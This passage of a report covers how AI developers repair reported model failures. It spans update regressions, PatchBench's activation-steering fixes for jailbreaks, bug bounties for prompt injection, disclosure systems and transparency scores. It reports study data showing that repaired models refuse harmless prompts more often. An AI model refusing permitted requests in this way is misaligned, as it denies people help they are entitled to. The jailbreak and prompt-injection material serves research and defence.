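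Newer versions often lost correct judgments, but the published rates are easy to misread. Under UMBRELA, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 35.6% on one set of queries and 38.7% on the other, compared with 55.8% and 60.3% for GPT-4o mini, so it must have lost at least about 36% of the older model's correct judgments. The paper describes the loss as 28.0% of those correct judgments, but that figure makes sense as a share of all judgments.

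Dividing the published rates by the older version's average accuracy gives approximate negative flip rates for UMBRELA:

| Update | Lost, as a share of all judgments | Approximate negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 22.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 48% |

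The conversion makes the biggest difference for Llama. Llama 3 was right only about 23% of the time, so a loss of 6.7% means the update reversed more than a quarter of its correct judgments. The low rate for the latest Gemini Flash update shows that large losses are not inevitable.

Yu and colleagues also warn against returning to a cheaper old version, because going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 turned 21.8% of judgments from correct to incorrect, while the upgrade did this to only 6.7%. The warning is sensible, but comparing the two figures gives no information beyond the accuracy scores. When both are shares of all judgments, the difference between them always equals the difference in accuracy, here about 15 points.

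### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes between model versions with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. Both models made more formatting mistakes in the code they wrote.

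Critics objected that the study measured changed formatting more than lost ability. For example, a new version might put a correct program between markers that format it for a chat window. A scorer that runs the whole reply, markers included, will record a failure. The added markers are a real problem for anyone using the model in an automated system, but the model can still write a correct program.

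GPT-4's fall to 51% accuracy on prime numbers could mean that it had lost an ability, or that it had stopped working through the problem and adopted a default answer. A model that always gives the same answer will score 50% if primes and composites are equally common. Separate scores for primes and composites would reveal a default, and prompting the model to show its working would help to test whether it still had the ability.

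The change in behaviour was real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave different answers to a repeated question. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, far too low to explain a 33-point drop. The critics dispute what the drop means, and they seem largely right about the programming results. Chen and colleagues themselves name a weaker ability to follow instructions as one common factor behind the changes.

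The relevance judgments raise the same problem with newer models. GPT-5 mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini with the UMBRELA prompt but slightly to moderately better with EXAM, so the UMBRELA result alone can't establish that the newer model is a worse judge. Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the reasons for lost judgments in the Gemini Flash family. It classified 18.3% of the EXAM cases as ones where the newer version reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. People checked only 50 of these classifications, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that some lost judgments come from assigning the wrong score rather than from misunderstanding the text.

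### Why a failure can disappear without a repair

Some failures disappear on retesting even if the model hasn't changed. If a model has a 30% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions, a tester who asks each question once will record about 300 failures. If the tester repeats those 300 questions, the same model will answer about 210 correctly. An update made between the two tests would therefore appear to have fixed 70% of the known failures, even if it had no effect. Asking each question many times before and after the update avoids this mistake.

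A real improvement can also be unintentional. A larger model, better training data or longer reasoning may remove a failure the developer had never heard of. GPT's error rate under search fell from 75% to 29%, about what one would expect from several years of general progress even if no one at OpenAI had worked through a list of failures.

A new version of a model can also accidentally learn the answer to a question that earlier versions famously got wrong, when people discuss the failure online and the discussion enters the training data. The screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* may show deliberate training on the strawberry question, but they can't easily rule out accidental learning.

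The cause may even lie outside the model, since a developer can change the hidden instructions, add a content filter or give a chatbot access to a program that counts letters. Testers may not know about a change, because a provider can point the same model name to an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

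Why a failure disappeared may not matter to users as long as the new version handles fresh variants of the input, but it matters for judging whether developers respond to reported failures. Showing that a repair was deliberate would require evidence of when the developer learned of the failure and what it changed, along with a test of otherwise identical versions with and without that change.

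## Repair experiments and developers' records: what follows a reported failure

A developer addresses failures systematically if it has a routine for taking each one from a report to a tested repair. The table shows the six steps of this routine, using the example of a report that a model answered 26 to the pencil problem with the erasers.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
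| Receive | Accepts the prompt, the reply and the model version | A dated entry |
| Reproduce | Runs the same prompt many times | A failure rate, such as 19 out of 20 |
| Assign | Gives the failure to a team that can change the system | A named team and a deadline |
| Repair | Changes the model, its hidden instructions or its filters | A description of the change |
| Retest | Tries new problems with irrelevant details, and similar ones without them | Results before and after the change |
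| Disclose | Tells the reporter and the public what happened | A published entry that links the report to the results |

A published repair rate would depend on which steps the developer counts. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports and reproduces 400 of the failures. It stops the original prompt from failing in 300 cases, but only 120 of these repairs also work on new variants of the prompt. The developer could truthfully claim to have repaired 75% of confirmed failures, although only 30% have a repair that also works on variants. Those 120 repairs are 12% of all reports, a rate that would be unfairly low if many of the other 600 reports were duplicates or mistakes.

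Outside researchers can study repairs and retests by changing open models themselves, but they need the developer's records for the other steps.

### Suppressing a jailbreak and checking what else changes

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 verified jailbreak failures as targets for repair. To collect them, the researchers gave 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and used WildGuard, a program that classifies replies, to find 6,380 unsafe answers. A language model ranked these answers by comparing them in pairs. People then reviewed the top 200 for each of the eight models and kept 50 clear failures per model.

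The tested repairs use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it writes, without changing its parameters. Researchers find a direction in those numbers associated with refusing, then shift the numbers along it. The simplest method, AST, does this for every prompt. CAST does it only when the prompt produces a particular internal pattern, AdaSteer adjusts the size of the shift according to a signal of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer learns an adjustment meant to preserve useful behaviour.

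Canesse and colleagues generated 29 related prompts for every failure to test how far each repair's effects extended beyond the original prompt. Nineteen were still harmful, including paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions. The other ten were harmless, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its dangerous words. If the original asked how to make a pistol fire silently, the harmless prompts might ask how to make a bicycle run silently or when governments began to regulate silencers.

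The table gives the results for two of the four models in the main experiment. The first column of figures covers the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants, and the last column gives accuracy on the MMLU benchmark.

| Model and repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, unrepaired | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| with AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
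| with AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| with AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| with CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B, unrepaired | 32.2% | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| with AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 95.8% | 51.7% |
| with AdaSteer | 77.2% | 96.0% | 50.2% |
| with AST | 89.9% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| with CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | 60.8% |

CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell by 26.3 points. Canesse and colleagues conclude that a general benchmark can miss serious damage to behavior closely related to the repaired failure.

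The opposite happened with Mistral, where AlphaSteer and AdaSteer lowered the score on harmless prompts by only 3 to 4 points but lowered the MMLU score by 10 to 12. A developer therefore needs both tests. The test with harmless prompts also counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so a wrong or confused answer would pass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy.

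Before any repair, the models refused nearly a third of the harmful prompts, even though each set of variants was built around a prompt the model had answered. A developer that tested the variants only after a repair could wrongly credit the repair with these refusals.

The repaired models probably refused somewhat more harmless prompts than the table shows, because WildGuard tends to undercount refusals. In a check of 202 replies, it missed 11 of the 78 refusals that people identified and wrongly labelled 4 of the other 124 replies as refusals.

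As in other tests of over-refusal, the harmless prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so the losses would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The main experiment also used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results depend on each method's settings. The experiment is still good evidence that a repair is not successful just because it blocks the reported prompt and most of its variants.

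### Correcting the form of an answer

Refusing to answer an ordinary question does not fix a wrong answer. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the right answer while the model was writing it. They tested small models on multiple-choice questions with stray spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:".

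The method, Token Constraint Decoding, starts with a list of permitted tokens, such as the letters A to E. At each step, the program calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

permitted token: score = p / τ

any other token: score = (p − γ) / τ

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token, γ (gamma) is a penalty, and τ (tau) is a scaling factor. The program adds up each token's scores over all the steps and picks the token with the highest total.

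Suppose there is one step, τ is 1, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.25 and "C" 0.10. With a penalty of 0.2, "The" still has the highest score, at 0.40. With a penalty of 0.5, its score falls to 0.10 and "B" has the highest score. A penalty of 1 rules out every token that isn't on the list, because no probability can exceed 1.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the small model Gemma3 1B scored 42.99% with clean prompts and 0% with the altered spacing. Yao and colleagues brought its score back to over 40% by combining the decoding method with an instruction listing the possible answers. The same combination raised Llama 3.2-3B from 34.31% to 56.09%, compared with 62.08% on clean prompts. The instruction alone was not enough, and on MMLU the decoding method alone raised scores only slightly.

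Gemma probably scored 0% because it was writing something other than a bare letter, and the scorer required an exact match. Random guessing among the five options would have scored about 20%, so the result doesn't show that Gemma had lost the knowledge needed for the test. Its accuracy rose sharply when the penalty reached 1, as expected if it gave most of the probability to tokens that weren't on the list. The method seems to have recovered answers that the model already preferred, rather than improving its understanding of the questions.

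This makes the repair useful for a program that needs a letter in a fixed format, but it can't help with most ordinary failures. Someone has to list the permitted answers in advance, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work well for answers of several tokens or open-ended reasoning. If a model subtracts the four pencils without erasers and gives 26 the highest probability, restricting its reply to numbers will not change the answer to 30.

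### Training on altered text

A developer can also add misspellings or misleading sentences to the training data. Two of the older studies tried this, and their results give reason to test the model on kinds of noise it wasn't trained on.

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, one of the reading-comprehension systems they had attacked, on paragraphs with misleading sentences added at the end. It then resisted that attack much better, but most of the gain disappeared when they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning and used different false answers. Belinkov and Bisk found that translation systems coped best with the kind of noise they had trained on and often failed on other kinds. Training on several kinds at once gave broader protection.

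Both studies date from 2017 and used much smaller systems, so they are weak evidence about current language models. The pattern is still a good reason not to accept a repair just because the model now handles the kind of noise it was trained on. If a developer trains on swapped letters, it should also test on missing words, errors from other keyboards and real messages from users.

### Which failures developers ask people to report

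An outside report can lead to a repair only if the developer accepts reports of that kind. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, including four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
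| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |

A vulnerability here is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, usually in software security. Someone who finds that typos lower a model's arithmetic score would struggle to fit the failure into any of these categories.

OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers attacks in which outside text takes control of an agent, if they work at least half the time. It also covers leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. The program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs separate campaigns for particular dangers. One of these, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of its biological safety questions.

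OpenAI's March announcement doesn't mention typo sensitivity or ordinary wrong answers. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The flaw that led a model to change an impossible dose of metoprolol to a plausible but wrong one might meet the first condition, but it is hard to say what discrete step would fix it. The pencil error would probably meet neither condition.

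Google's reward programme does not cover hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, so a wrong answer alone presumably doesn't qualify. SecurityWeek reports that the programme also excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which outside text takes control of a model, but that Google encourages researchers to report them. Longpre and colleagues, however, report that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack qualify.

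Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm difficult to assess. Google pays the first person to report a problem, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. The number of possible jailbreaks may also be unlimited.

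These are sensible reasons not to pay for each failing prompt, especially for typos. If every misspelling that changed an answer earned a reward, a program could generate thousands of claims overnight. The reasons are less convincing as a case against keeping records, because a developer could group reports by failure mode, much as Huang and colleagues clustered the failures from their search, and count the eraser and round-loaf examples as one problem.

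The scope of a bounty is also weak evidence of what developers fix on their own initiative. Outside any reward programme, a company may learn about failures caused by typos from its own tests or from users who mark an answer as bad.

### Getting a report to someone who can act on it

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes extending coordinated disclosure, which software companies have used for about 30 years, to AI flaws beyond security. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability privately, the company gets enough time to fix it, and the details then become public. Following this procedure also helps protect researchers from legal disputes by showing that they acted in good faith. Public catalogues give known software vulnerabilities standard identifiers.

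Reports of language model failures often have too little information for the developer to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The same name can refer to different versions a few months apart, so a developer might test the wrong one and conclude that the report was mistaken.

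The same flaw may affect several companies. Eight of the 12 reporting systems have some form of coordination between organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

PatchBench gives a rough idea of how often sharing might help. Its 400 failures come from 309 different prompts, 68 of which appear in the lists for at least two models. The true overlap is probably larger, because each list contains only 50 failures and may omit other prompts the model failed on.

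Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool redirects cases involving such material to the proper authorities. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and up to 30 are available. The tool produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers and public databases at once.

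The reporting form accepts all flaws, so it would cover a failure caused by a typo. Its designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions with real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or helps developers handle reports faster. The form covers only the start of the process.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar network in which organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. It also recommends feeding the findings into later tests, which would let a developer retest old failures and try new variants before every release.

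### What companies disclose after release

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Seven concern monitoring after release:

- a public bug bounty
- a procedure for reporting flaws
- a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers
- reporting of security incidents
- reporting of misuse
- coordination with governments
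- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they report

The companies averaged 43% on these seven items. IBM met all of them, OpenAI five, Anthropic four, Google three and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

None of the seven measures whether the developer repaired reported flaws. IBM's perfect score means that it publishes its procedures, but doesn't show whether they work. A company with a low score could have a good repair routine that it doesn't publish.

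All 13 companies publish a change log, where they could record repairs. But someone who reported a failure could not tell from an entry like "improved handling of long prompts" whether the developer had reproduced the failure or tested any variants of it. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work, and no company released enough material for outsiders to repeat such an evaluation.

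The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed before.

No public dataset appears to link reported input failures to verified repairs, so people outside the companies cannot calculate what share of reports leads to a repair, or how many repairs work on new variants of the input. A developer may fix a failure without announcing it, so the missing records are not evidence of neglect.

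Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details because publishing risks could expose them to lawsuits, and because competition discourages openness about how they build models. They also mention that Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for some of their secrecy. Security is a strong reason not to publish a working jailbreak, particularly if other models have the same weakness. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the prompt and results for the pencil problem, which would help an attacker very little.

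A developer could publish totals without releasing any dangerous prompts. For each failure mode, it could give the number of reports, the share it reproduced, the date of the repair, and the results before and after the repair on variants of the reported prompts and on harmless prompts. Outsiders would still have to trust the totals unless an independent tester could see the underlying cases.

### What the law requires

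The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with penalties for breaches from 2 August 2026. According to Wan and colleagues, the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. Its duties to assess and reduce risk apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale, and the European Commission can order a developer to reduce such a risk. These provisions do not appear to require developers to repair every reported input failure. The Act's rules on serious incidents could apply if a wrong dose injured a patient, but they would not cover a harmless error such as miscounting pencils.

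Illinois plans to require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own procedure for handling reports, but the developer would have to repair a particular failure only if that procedure or another legal rule required it.
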